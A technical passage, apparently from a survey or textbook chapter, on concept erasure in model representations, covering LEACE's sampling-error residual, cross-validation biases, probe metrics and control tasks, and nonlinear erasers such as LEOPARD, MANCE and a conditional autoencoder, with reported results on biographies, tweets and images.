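The eraser removes the estimated difference between the class means, which only approximates the true difference. He and colleagues derive the size of the difference that remains for a two-class concept. They work in whitened coordinates, where the variance within each class is about 1 in every direction.

Let δ be the true difference, n the number of fitting examples and p the share in the first class. The estimate is δ + ξ, where ξ is sampling error. The two class means come from np and n(1 − p) examples, so each coordinate of ξ has variance

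1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p))

Projecting out δ + ξ removes most of δ but leaves a part equal in size to the component of ξ perpendicular to the removed direction. That component has d − 1 coordinates, where d is the dimension of the representation, so the squared length of the remaining difference is about

(d − 1) / (np(1 − p))

For a fixed class balance, this residual grows in proportion to d/n. It does not depend on how strongly the representation originally encoded the concept, provided that δ is long compared with ξ. (If δ is short, the residual is smaller, because the projection cannot leave more than was there.)

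If the classes are Gaussian, a linear score along the residual has an AUROC of Φ(√(residual/2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives values for BERT's 768 dimensions.

| Fitting examples | Residual, balanced classes | AUROC | Residual, 10% in one class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.07 | 0.89 | 8.52 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
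| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

He and colleagues treat these AUROCs as a rough upper reference, because a real probe has to estimate the residual's direction from its own data. On CelebA, linear probes had average held-out AUROCs between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model. Each eraser was fitted on roughly 93,000 photographs. With that many photographs and balanced classes, the formula gives 0.55, so sampling error in the class means could account for the whole excess over 0.5.

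For a two-class concept, fitting the erasure on more examples reduces this residual, especially if the added examples are from the rarer class. Choosing a better range for the projection does not, because LEACE, SPLINCE and mean projection share a null space.

### Small samples and scores below chance

Fitting the eraser on all the data before dividing it into folds causes a different error. The class means are equal over the whole dataset, so any difference in the training folds must be balanced by an opposite difference in the test fold. Suppose there are five equal folds with the same class proportions, and the women's mean along some direction is 0.1 higher than the men's in the four training folds. The women's mean must then be 0.4 lower than the men's in the test fold. A probe that learns this direction from the training folds ranks the test examples in the wrong order, and its score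 falls below chance.

Brain-imaging researchers met this problem when they removed confounds, such as age, from scan data before predicting something else. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* found that regressing out a confound on the whole dataset led to below-chance accuracies in some realistic scenarios. The bias disappeared when the researchers ran the regression separately within each fold. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compared the two procedures for predicting sex from brain scans, with brain size and age as confounds. Removing the confounds within each fold gave scores closer to performance on out-of-sample data.

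Even a constant probe, which always predicts the more common class in its training data, can score below chance. In a dataset of 100 women and 100 men, each person can be tested with a probe trained on the other 199. When the test person is a woman, the training data contain 99 women and 100 men, so the probe predicts a man. The reverse happens for each man, so the accuracy is 0%. Folds with equal class proportions prevent this. Pooling the scores from all 200 probes would give an AUROC of 0 for the same reason, but He and colleagues compute the AUROC within each fold and then average.

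Other deviations from 0.5 are noise. To estimate its size, He and colleagues shuffled the concept labels in the probe's training data and repeated the test, computing AUROCs within groups that share a task label. They required a real score to exceed 0.5 by a margin based on the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled scores. The margin was 0.023 on CelebA but 0.079 on a set of 19,237 chest X-rays, where one of the four combinations of task and concept labels had only 34 images per test fold. On small datasets, AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.55 may therefore both be indistinguishable from chance.

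### Accuracy, cross-entropy, AUROC and description length

*Accuracy* is easy to understand but does not measure information that leaves the most likely class unchanged. A chest tube appears in 7.4% of the chest X-rays, so always guessing "no tube" is 92.6% accurate. A probe could give one image a 1% probability of a tube and another 40%, and still have the same accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, reduces this problem if the probe is trained or thresholded for it, because a constant guess always scores 50%.

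Accuracy can also exceed the majority rate when linear guardedness holds, as in the earlier example of a threshold that is correct 90% of the time. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, a brain-imaging paper, notes that a linear classifier can distinguish two conditions with equal means by their noise covariances.

*Cross-entropy* matches the definition of guardedness most closely, since the trivially attainable loss minus the probe's loss estimates V-information. On held-out data, this estimate can be negative if the probe is overconfident. Suppose the classes are balanced and a probe is right 60% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 90%. Its loss is 1.42 bits, worse than the 1 bit of a constant guess. If it gave its answer a probability of 60% instead, its loss would be 0.97 bits, revealing the leakage. The probe's probabilities therefore need adjusting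 on validation data before its loss is measured.

*AUROC* needs no threshold and is unaffected by overconfidence, because it depends only on how the scores rank the examples. Its chance level is 0.5 for any class balance. But the overall AUROC can be 0.5 even when the scores rank examples informatively within subgroups. AUROC also ignores the size of the scores, so a probe whose weights should be zero but are still 0.00001 when training stops gets the same AUROC as one with proportionally larger weights. An unfinished optimisation can therefore look like leakage. He and colleagues ran their logistic regressions in double precision with a very strict stopping rule.

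*Minimum description length* measures both how well a probe predicts and how much data it needs. In the online version, a sender transmits the concept labels to a receiver who already has the vectors. The sender transmits the first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use its probabilities to encode and decode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far. The code length of each later label is the probe's cross-entropy loss on it.

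Encoding 1,000 balanced labels with a constant guess takes 1,000 bits. If the probe reaches a loss of 0.5 bits per label after 100 labels, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.5 = 550 bits. If it needs 900 labels to reach the same loss, the total is 950 bits. The final accuracy could be the same in both cases. A variational version instead adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports description length alongside accuracy, and computes it on the full training set for two of its three datasets. If the same examples were used to fit the eraser, these description lengths have the in-sample problem. Description length can also miss information that a probe would find only with more examples than the dataset contains.

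### Control tasks and what probe accuracy means

A flexible probe may score highly after erasure largely because it has memorised words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. For part of speech, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the 45 real ones, drawn according to how common the tags are. The word keeps that tag in every context, so a probe can only learn the control task by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

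They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Their probes used vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a language model whose word vectors depend on context:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

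The larger nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its extra capacity mostly helped it to memorise. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Smaller training sets improved selectivity for part of speech, because the real task needs fewer examples than memorisation does.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

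*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for the task therefore just memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy reflects only what the probe itself learns. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on part of speech, although the paper's other experiments suggested that this probe learned the least by itself. A representation that identifies words already contains much of the information the control task requires.

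*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers description length as an alternative and argues that it does not require tuning the probe for selectivity. The paper uses a two-hidden-layer probe with Hewitt and Liang's default settings, which are not selective.

Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends on the state's position in the reasoning, so a probe could use position to predict it. To control for this, one task shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC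 than their controls, by averages of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The meaning of low selectivity after an erasure depends on why the concept was erased. If a probe recovers part of speech by identifying each word and applying the usual tag it has memorised for that word, the representation may no longer encode grammar itself. That distinction matters for studying how the network works. For privacy or fairness, however, recovery by memorisation is still leakage, because the person using the probe obtains the label.

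### A soft filter compared with linear erasure

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, applied most of the test procedure to an edit that weakens directions without deleting them. Their filter, a conceptor complement, is fitted to the covariance of vectors in which a concept is present. It multiplies the deviation from the mean along each principal direction by

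1 / (1 + α²λ)

where λ is the variance in that direction and α sets the filter's strength. Directions with more variance shrink more, but none shrinks to zero.

The concepts were seven traits of a chatbot's answers, such as sycophancy and humour. For each trait, three language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters answered 20 questions under five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair asked for the trait and the other for its opposite. Each answer gave one vector, averaged over up to 50 generated tokens, for a total of 200 vectors per model and trait. Each of five folds used 120 vectors to fit the eraser, 40 to train and tune a new logistic regression, and 40 to compute the final score. All answers to the same question were kept in the same one of these three sets.

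The table gives averages over the models and traits. Relative edit size is the squared change divided by the squared distance of the vectors from their mean.

| Edit | Dimensions removed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Relative edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.893 | 0.928 | 0 |
| Soft filter | 0 | 0.893 | 0.928 | 0.001 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.663 | 0.730 | 0.079 |
| INLP | 1 | 0.829 | 0.895 | 0.079 |
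| INLP | 20 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.551 |
| Random projection | 1 | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.021 |
| Random projection | 20 | 0.891 | 0.927 | 0.439 |

The new probes scored the same after the soft filter as they did on unedited vectors. LEACE lowered the scores about as much as 20 rounds of INLP did, with an edit one seventh the size. The random projections barely affected the scores, so losing dimensions does not explain the drop. Edit size is also an unlikely explanation, because removing 20 random dimensions changed the vectors much more than LEACE did.

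Still, 0.663 is well above the 0.5 of a constant guess. Each eraser had only 120 fitting examples, far too few to estimate the difference in means accurately for vectors with between 1,536 and 4,096 coordinates. The held-out score therefore reflects the sample size at least as much as the method.

#### Why an invertible edit cannot pass

The experiment alone is a weak test of soft filtering, because the filter changed the vectors so little. At the chosen strength, it shrank no direction by more than about 17% in fits to the full data. The stronger argument is a short proof that Razdan and Balamurugan give for their filter, and it applies to any affine edit r(x) = Ax + b with an invertible matrix A. For any linear score w·x + c on the original vectors, define v = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

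w·x + c = v·r(x) + c − v·b

The right-hand side is a linear score on the edited vectors, with new weights and a new constant. Every linear probe on the original vectors therefore has an exact counterpart after the edit, with the same predictions, loss, accuracy and AUROC. Class means that differed before the edit also still differ after it, because an invertible A cannot map a non-zero vector to zero. An affine eraser must therefore map at least one direction to zero, and the random projections show that the choice of direction matters.

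A penalty on large weights can make a probe miss a concept that is still linearly detectable. If an edit multiplies the only informative direction by 0.01, the probe needs a weight 100 times as large to make the same predictions, and a squared penalty on that weight becomes 10,000 times as large. A probe with a fixed penalty might then score near chance even though the edit removed no information. Tuning the penalty over a wide range on validation data guards against this mistake.

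### What a failed probe establishes

When a new probe does no better than a constant guess, the result applies only to the family of probes tested. On CelebA, small neural networks recovered most of what the linear probes missed. The result also depends on the training procedure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* trains its neural probes for at most 20 iterations at a learning rate of 0.0001, and a probe that stops before reaching its best loss can miss information that the same architecture could use.

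The result also depends on the distribution of the test data. When Razdan and Balamurugan held out whole pairs of instructions from training, the AUROC after LEACE was 0.691, compared with 0.730 when they held out questions. Edited vectors for people, topics or instructions outside the sample may reveal more or less of the concept.

A new probe's result also depends on how many examples it was trained on. The eraser in the earlier table that was fitted on 10,000 balanced examples in 768 dimensions leaves a residual of 0.31. If someone knows the covariance within each class and only has to estimate the remaining difference in means from new edited vectors, the expected AUROC is about 0.55 with 1,000 labelled vectors, 0.61 with 10,000, and 0.65 with 100,000. A small test set might not distinguish 0.55 from chance.

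## What nonlinear classifiers still recover

In a linearly guarded representation, the class means are equal, but the classes can still differ in their spread or in how their coordinates correlate, and a nonlinear classifier can use those differences. A small neural network predicts gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies almost as well after LEACE as before.

### Equal means, different shapes

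Suppose a representation consists of four tight, equally common clusters at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the concept is the sign of x₁x₂, so the first two clusters are positive and the other two are negative. Both class means are at the origin, so Σxz is zero and LEACE returns every vector unchanged. A nonlinear classifier can still recover every label from the sign of the product of the two coordinates.

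A neural network with four hidden units can do the same by computing |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which equals 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class. Each absolute value is the sum of two units that replace negative inputs with zero.

Classes can also have equal means and different variances. Suppose classes A and B are equally common and Gaussian with mean 0, but A has variance 1 and B has variance 9. Points far from zero probably belong to B. The best rule is quadratic. It assigns a point to B when x² is above about 2.47, and it is right 74% of the time. The best single threshold on x is right 62% of the time, but logistic regression would not find it because its best slope is zero.

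Small differences in variance add up over many dimensions. Suppose 768 coordinates are independent, each with variance 1 in class A and 1.2 in class B. A classifier that uses one coordinate can reach only about 52% accuracy. But the sum of the squares of all 768 averages 768 in class A and 922 in class B, with standard deviations of 39 and 47. A classifier that applies a threshold between those averages reaches about 96% accuracy.

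In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that a quadratic reader could recover information that LEACE had left in the covariance of a vision model's representations. They also report that training a model against a probe can leave the concept encoded nonlinearly.

### How much neural probes recover after linear erasure

The early evidence came from Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), which examined word embeddings that others had debiased, including those of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Words with a similar gender bias in the original embedding still clustered together, and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel could predict a word's original bias from its debiased vector. Ravfogel and colleagues later recovered much of the remaining information with a linear classifier, so the earlier result didn't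 show that it was nonlinear.

LEACE allows a cleaner test because it makes the class means exactly equal on the data it is fitted to. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses LEACE as a baseline on three datasets, with a new neural probe from the scikit-learn library.

| Vectors | Concept | Constant guess | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words | Gender bias, two groups | 50% | 100% | 96.3% |
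| GloVe words | Gender bias, three groups | 33.3% | 100% | 81.1% |
| BERT biographies | Gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Tweets | Race | 50% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

For the biographies, LEACE lowered the network's accuracy by less than one point. Training the probes longer might have recovered more. LEACE had little effect on other predictions, where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.8% for professions and from 75.8% to 75.7% for sentiment in the tweets.

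The leakage varies a lot between concepts and models. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. It erased sycophancy, gender and the safety of a response, each separately, from the middle layer of each model, for a total of 39 cases. After LEACE, a newly trained neural probe with 128 hidden units was on average 18.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority class. Its accuracy was within half a point of that baseline in only five cases.

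Sampling error in the class means is unlikely to explain this excess. For each dataset, the eraser and the probes were trained on the same 7,200 examples, and LEACE had made the class means equal on those examples. The probe therefore had to learn some other difference between the classes.

On photographs of faces, the same researchers found only 4 to 7 points of leakage after LEACE and other baselines. But they used 1,200 training images per attribute, and a neural probe trained on so few examples may miss patterns it would find with more data.

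### Matching means and covariances

Since a quadratic classifier can use differences in covariance, an obvious next step is to equalise the covariances too. One affine map applied to all the vectors can do this only by deleting a great deal. If D is the difference between the two class covariance matrices, a map P changes it to PDPᵀ, so the requirement is

PDPᵀ = 0

When D has p positive eigenvalues, q negative ones and no zeros, P can keep at most min(p, q) dimensions. In the four-cluster example, D has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so P can keep one dimension, and keeping only x₁ works. In the one-dimensional example with variances 1 and 9, P can't keep any. If D has no zero eigenvalues for BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, P must delete at least 384 dimensions.

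Singh and colleagues avoid this cost by using a different affine map for each class. To move a source class s onto a target class t, they use

x′ = mₜ + A(x − mₛ), with A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2)

where m is a class mean and Σ a class covariance matrix. The edited source class then has exactly the mean and covariance of the target class. This is also the affine edit that achieves the match with the smallest mean squared change. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations, so the map divides the points of the class with variance 9 by 3 and leaves the other class alone.

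Unlike LEACE, this edit needs the class label of every new example, because it has to know which points to divide.

Two classes with the same mean and covariance can still differ in the rest of their distributions. Suppose each of the four clusters has a Gaussian spread with standard deviation 0.1 in every direction, and an affine map gives the positive class the mean and covariance of the negative class. The map stretches the positive class about 14 times along the diagonal from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), where it previously had only this small spread, and squeezes its two clusters together. The positive class becomes one long cloud along the diagonal, while the negative class still has two tight clusters there, each about 1.4 from the centre. A classifier that checks whether a point is close to either negative cluster is right about 90% of the time.

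In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tested how much of a concept survives such edits. They took last-layer vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B for equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts, and trained new probes to predict toxicity.

| Edit | Accuracy on the edited vectors | Accuracy after applying the inverse map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | |
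| Matching the means | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Matching the means and covariances | 71.3% | 84.9% |

Matching both moments lowered the probe's accuracy to about the 71.4% that the prompt's topic alone allows. But the map is invertible, and anyone who knows it can undo most of the protection. Matching only the means made toxicity easier to predict than from the original vectors. This suggests that the shift left a trace of the label, as Oracle LEACE can.

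A less demanding option needs no labels after fitting. After applying LEACE, Avitan and colleagues projected out the two eigenvectors of D with the largest absolute eigenvalues. This lowered the average leakage in their 39 cases from 18.6 to 8.9 points. Sycophancy became essentially undetectable, with an average accuracy of 56.3% against 56.0% for the majority guess. Accuracy remained 14.8 points above the majority guess for gender and 11.5 points above it for safety.

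Removing eigenvectors to equalise covariances can delete more than necessary. In the four-cluster example, the two eigenvectors span the whole plane, so removing both deletes everything, even though keeping x₁ would have been safe. Removing only one leaves one class at the centre and the other on both sides of it.

### Erasing in kernel space

Kernel methods extend linear erasure to nonlinear features. A kernel implicitly maps each vector x to a longer list of features, such as all products of two coordinates, and a linear classifier on those features is a nonlinear classifier on x. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues applied the game between a projection and a predictor to such features in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (2022). They prevented a particular kind of nonlinear classifier from predicting the concept, but other kinds could still predict it.

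In the four-cluster example, a quadratic kernel gives the features x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. The fifth equals the concept, and each of the other four has the same mean in both classes. Linear erasure in this space therefore sets x₁x₂ to a constant, and no linear classifier can recover the concept from the five edited features. But x₁ and x₂ remain, so a neural network given the edited features can multiply them to recover the concept.

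A second difficulty is that no vector in the original space has the edited features, which are x₁ = ±1, x₂ = ±1 and a product of 0. The method has to look for an original-space vector whose features come close, and the approximation can bring the concept back.

A later method, Obliviator by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), trains an encoder to reduce a kernel measure of dependence between the representation and the concept, transforms the result in kernel space, and then repeats both steps with a new encoder. In Avitan and colleagues' tests, Obliviator reached the majority rate in 13 of the 39 cases when they allowed accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender, to drop by at most three points.

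### Repeated edits against a neural probe

Retraining the adversary is another response to the transfer problem. INLP does this with linear classifiers, and Avitan and colleagues' own method, MANCE, does it with neural ones. Each round edits every vector separately:

1. Take the current probe, retrained from scratch every eighth round, and compute the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
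2. Find the nearest neighbours of the vector among the original, unedited vectors, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along the neighbours' directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving the vector by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

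The third step is based on the hypothesis that real representations lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If so, an edit that stays near the surface should do less damage to other concepts.

The strongest version first applies LEACE and the covariance projection. It met a limit of three points' loss on the control concept in 37 of the 39 cases, with an average leakage of 0.0 points in those cases. A version that followed the probe's direction without the restriction to neighbouring directions met the same limit in 30 cases, with an average leakage of 9.8 points. This supports the hypothesis, although the unrestricted version used one fixed step size for all vectors and might have done better with another.

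The actual leakage is probably higher than the near-zero result suggests, for two reasons. First, the eraser and the final probe used the same training examples. An eraser trained for 60 rounds against neural networks on one set of examples can overfit to that set, as a linear eraser can, so a probe trained on separate edited examples might find more leakage. Second, the researchers used the test data to select the result, scoring the edited vectors on it at every round and reporting the round with the least leakage.

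The method is also slow, taking about eight minutes for one model and concept, compared with four seconds for LEACE. It has no single matrix to apply to new inputs, so every new vector requires its own search for neighbours.

### Matching whole distributions

Density matching tries to make the classes indistinguishable in every respect, instead of defeating one classifier after another. LEOPARD, the method of *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for an orthogonal projection after which all classes have the same distribution. It compares distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If a and a′ are random vectors from class A, and b and b′ from class B, then

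MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

The kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) measures similarity. It is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. MMD is therefore positive when vectors resemble their own class more than the other. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the four-cluster example with σ² = 2, two vectors from the same class are equally likely to be in the same cluster, with similarity 1, or in opposite clusters, with similarity 0.135, so their average similarity is 0.568. Vectors from different classes always have similarity 0.368. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 0.736 = 0.40, even though the class means are equal. Projecting onto the first coordinate reduces MMD² to 0, because both classes are then at 1 and −1 equally often. Projecting onto the diagonal through (1, 1) does not reduce MMD² to 0, because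 it puts the negative class at the centre and the positive class on either side.

LEOPARD uses gradient descent to find a projection that reduces MMD. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and the algorithm adjusts a matrix with that many columns, using a penalty to keep the columns perpendicular and of unit length. The more effective version first makes the class means equal with an orthogonal projection based on LEACE. With 250 of 768 dimensions kept, gender accuracy on the biographies was 59.7% with this first step and 88.2% without it. Minimizing MMD on finite samples is evidently a poor way to remove a strong linear signal.

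The table also includes FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each class.

| Eraser | Dimensions in the output | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD with the linear step | 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| LEOPARD with the linear step | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
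| LEOPARD with the linear step | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD with the linear step | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Constant guess | | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD had to remove more than 600 dimensions to bring a neural probe within about two points of a constant guess, and this lowered profession accuracy by about 15 points. Some of that loss is unavoidable because professions differ in their share of women. It is hard to say how much, since an orthogonal projection also discards everything else in the deleted dimensions.

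Erasure did less damage to word vectors. With 125 of 300 dimensions kept, a probe separated male-biased from female-biased words with 51.8% accuracy, and the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

LEOPARD's restriction to orthogonal projections, which can only keep or delete information, hurt its results on the tweets. LEOPARD kept 15 of 300 dimensions, and the probe still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM use nonlinear maps, which can also rearrange information, and with each of them accuracy was 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment.

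### A conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues use a nonlinear map and choose it by how well the original vector can be rebuilt. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a vector into a code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the vector from the code. In their version the decoder also receives the concept label. The code z = e(x) then doesn't need to contain the concept, because the decoder d(z, c) gets it separately. Training minimises

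mean squared reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c)

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is another kernel measure. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only when the code and the concept are independent. The weight λ sets how much erasure counts relative to reconstruction during training. After training, the code is the erased representation.

The four clusters have an exact solution. The encoder keeps z = x₁, which is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes, so no classifier can learn anything about the class from z. The decoder also receives c, which is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, and returns (z, cz), which is the original vector.

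#### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theorem applies when X = f(U, C), where C is the concept, U is everything else and is independent of C, and different pairs (U, C) always give different vectors. It also requires ideal training, in which the decoder reconstructs X perfectly and the code Z is independent of C in the whole population. Under these conditions, Z contains as much information about X as any code computed from X that is independent of C can.

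The proof, which the paper gives for discrete variables, is short. Z is a function of X, so learning C as well as X adds nothing to what X reveals about Z, and I(X; Z) equals the information that X and C together give about Z. Splitting this into the part from C and the part from X once C is known gives

I(X; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C)

The first term is zero because Z and C are independent. The second is H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C), where H is the remaining uncertainty. If X can be reconstructed perfectly from Z and C, then H(X | Z, C) is zero and I(X; Z) = H(X | C). No code independent of C can give a higher I(X; Z), because H(X | Z, C) is never negative.

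Most of the protection comes from the premise that Z and C are independent, because no classifier can then predict C from Z. The theorem adds that if reconstruction is also perfect, the code has kept as much information as possible. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that training reaches either condition. They also prove a weaker result for imperfect reconstruction. If small errors in x correspond to at most proportionally small errors in U, a low reconstruction error implies that U can be approximately recovered from the code and the label.

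A code that keeps as much information as possible can still lose the information a task needs. In the four-cluster example, z = x₁ and z = x₂ are equally good codes, and no code independent of c can contain both coordinates. If the encoder keeps x₁ and the task depends on x₂, the code is useless for the task. x₂ can still be recovered from the code together with c, but the erasure is meant to withhold c.

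The assumption that U and C are independent is also doubtful for the standard datasets. In the biographies, gender correlates with profession, so a U that contained the person's profession would depend on gender. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of such dependence on synthetic data, where they made a concept with four values depend on one of three hidden coordinates and varied the strength of the dependence. A neural probe's accuracy at predicting the concept stayed near the 25% chance level at every strength. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost fully recoverable from the code, while the related one gradually became less recoverable as the dependence grew.

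#### Results on biographies and tweets

On BERT's vectors for the biographies, with λ = 5, a probe with five hidden layers predicted gender with 54.7% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for a constant guess. Profession accuracy was 72.3%, about eight points lower than on the original vectors. At a slightly weaker setting, with gender accuracy around 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% with the autoencoder. With Obliviator, it was about 56%, or 61% when Obliviator could use profession labels. Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator themselves, and for every method they reported the training run, out of five, with the largest gap between task and concept accuracy.

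The autoencoder erased gender less completely on some other models. On vectors from LLaMA-3.2-1B, profession accuracy was about 81%, but the probe still predicted gender with about 63% accuracy.

The researchers also tried three other families of probes, because one family can miss what another finds. Each cell lists the concept accuracy, then the task accuracy. For the tweets, the two tasks are predicting whether a tweet mentions another user and predicting its sentiment.

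| Probe | Biographies: gender, profession | Tweets: race, mention | Tweets: race, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 55.6%, 73.3% | 52.9%, 69.1% | 64.1%, 67.2% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 54.3%, 75.4% | 56.0%, 70.7% | 63.8%, 65.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8%, 74.8% | 57.3%, 70.3% | 62.4%, 62.1% |
| Constant guess, concept only | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

On race in the mention data, the network scored less than three points above chance, but a classifier that used the labels of the nearest edited vectors scored seven points above chance. Testing only the network would have suggested that almost no information about race remained.

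The researchers also tested directly whether the code and the concept were independent. They computed HSIC between the two on held-out tweets, then shuffled the concept labels 500 times to see how large HSIC would be by chance. If the two are independent, a test at the 5% level should reject independence for about one in 20 samples.

| Tweets per sample | Rejections, mention data | Rejections, sentiment data |
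|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

On the original BERT vectors, the test rejected independence in all 20 samples of each size. The autoencoder removed most of the dependence, reducing HSIC by a factor of at least 67 on both datasets. But some dependence remained, so the trained model does not meet the theorem's condition.

### The conjecture that general erasure is intractable

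Belrose and colleagues conjectured in *LEACE* that nonlinear erasure is intractable in general. Their argument is cryptographic. Suppose, for example, that each representation contains a random string and one more bit, which is the concept label encrypted with a secret key and that string. Anyone with the key can recover the label every time, but without the key the extra bit looks random and unrelated to the concept.

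Someone fitting an eraser has the vectors and the labels, but not the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient procedure can distinguish this dataset from one in which the last bit is random or encodes something useful and unrelated. Deleting the last bit would remove the concept, as would deleting the whole vector, but it is hard to find out what to delete while keeping the rest. For the same reason, no efficient test can confirm that a representation is independent of a concept, however many probes fail to predict it.

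This does not contradict Simai and colleagues' theorem, which describes a code that is already independent of the concept but gives no procedure guaranteed to find one. In the encrypted case, training could drive its estimate of HSIC close to zero while the last bit stayed in the code. The estimate would be wrong about the population, but detecting the error would require the key or an infeasible number of examples.

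The conjecture is about the worst case, and nobody has shown that trained networks encrypt gender or race. In the experiments above, ordinary neural networks and nearest-neighbour lookups recovered the remaining information from a few thousand examples or more. Against such classifiers, the practical limit on erasure has been the loss of task accuracy. On the BERT biographies, bringing neural probes close to the performance of a constant guess has lowered profession accuracy by about 6 to 29 points, depending on the method.

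## What a task label or task prediction still gives away

The probes in the earlier tests received only the edited representation, but in practice people often have less information than that, or more. A recruiter may see only the profession that a classifier predicts from an edited vector, while a hospital that receives edited vectors of X-rays may also know each patient's diagnosis. A prediction contains less information than the vector it came from, but it can make the concept detectable to a linear classifier. Knowing the task label can also expose the concept, because linear classifiers may detect it among examples with the same label even when they cannot detect it in the whole dataset.

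### Predictions with two possible values

Suppose a researcher erases gender from a representation, trains a classifier on the edited vectors to predict sentiment, and publishes only the predictions, Ŷ. Guarding the vectors does not by itself stop these predictions from revealing gender, because further computation can increase V-information.

*Log-linear Guardedness* proves that a two-valued prediction Ŷ cannot leak the concept if V is the family of discretised log-linear models. Such a model computes a probability as logistic regression does, then outputs δ if that probability is at least one half and 1 − δ otherwise. With δ = 0.9, for example, the model can only output 90% or 10%. By the theorem, if these models extract less than ε of V-information about the concept from the edited vectors, they also extract less than ε from Ŷ.

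The proof converts every model that takes Ŷ as input into one that takes the vectors. Ŷ is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If a discretised model gives the same output for both values of Ŷ, a constant model on the vectors matches it. Otherwise it outputs δ for one value and 1 − δ for the other, and a discretised model on the vectors with the same boundary gives the same outputs. Any loss achievable from Ŷ is therefore achievable from the vectors.

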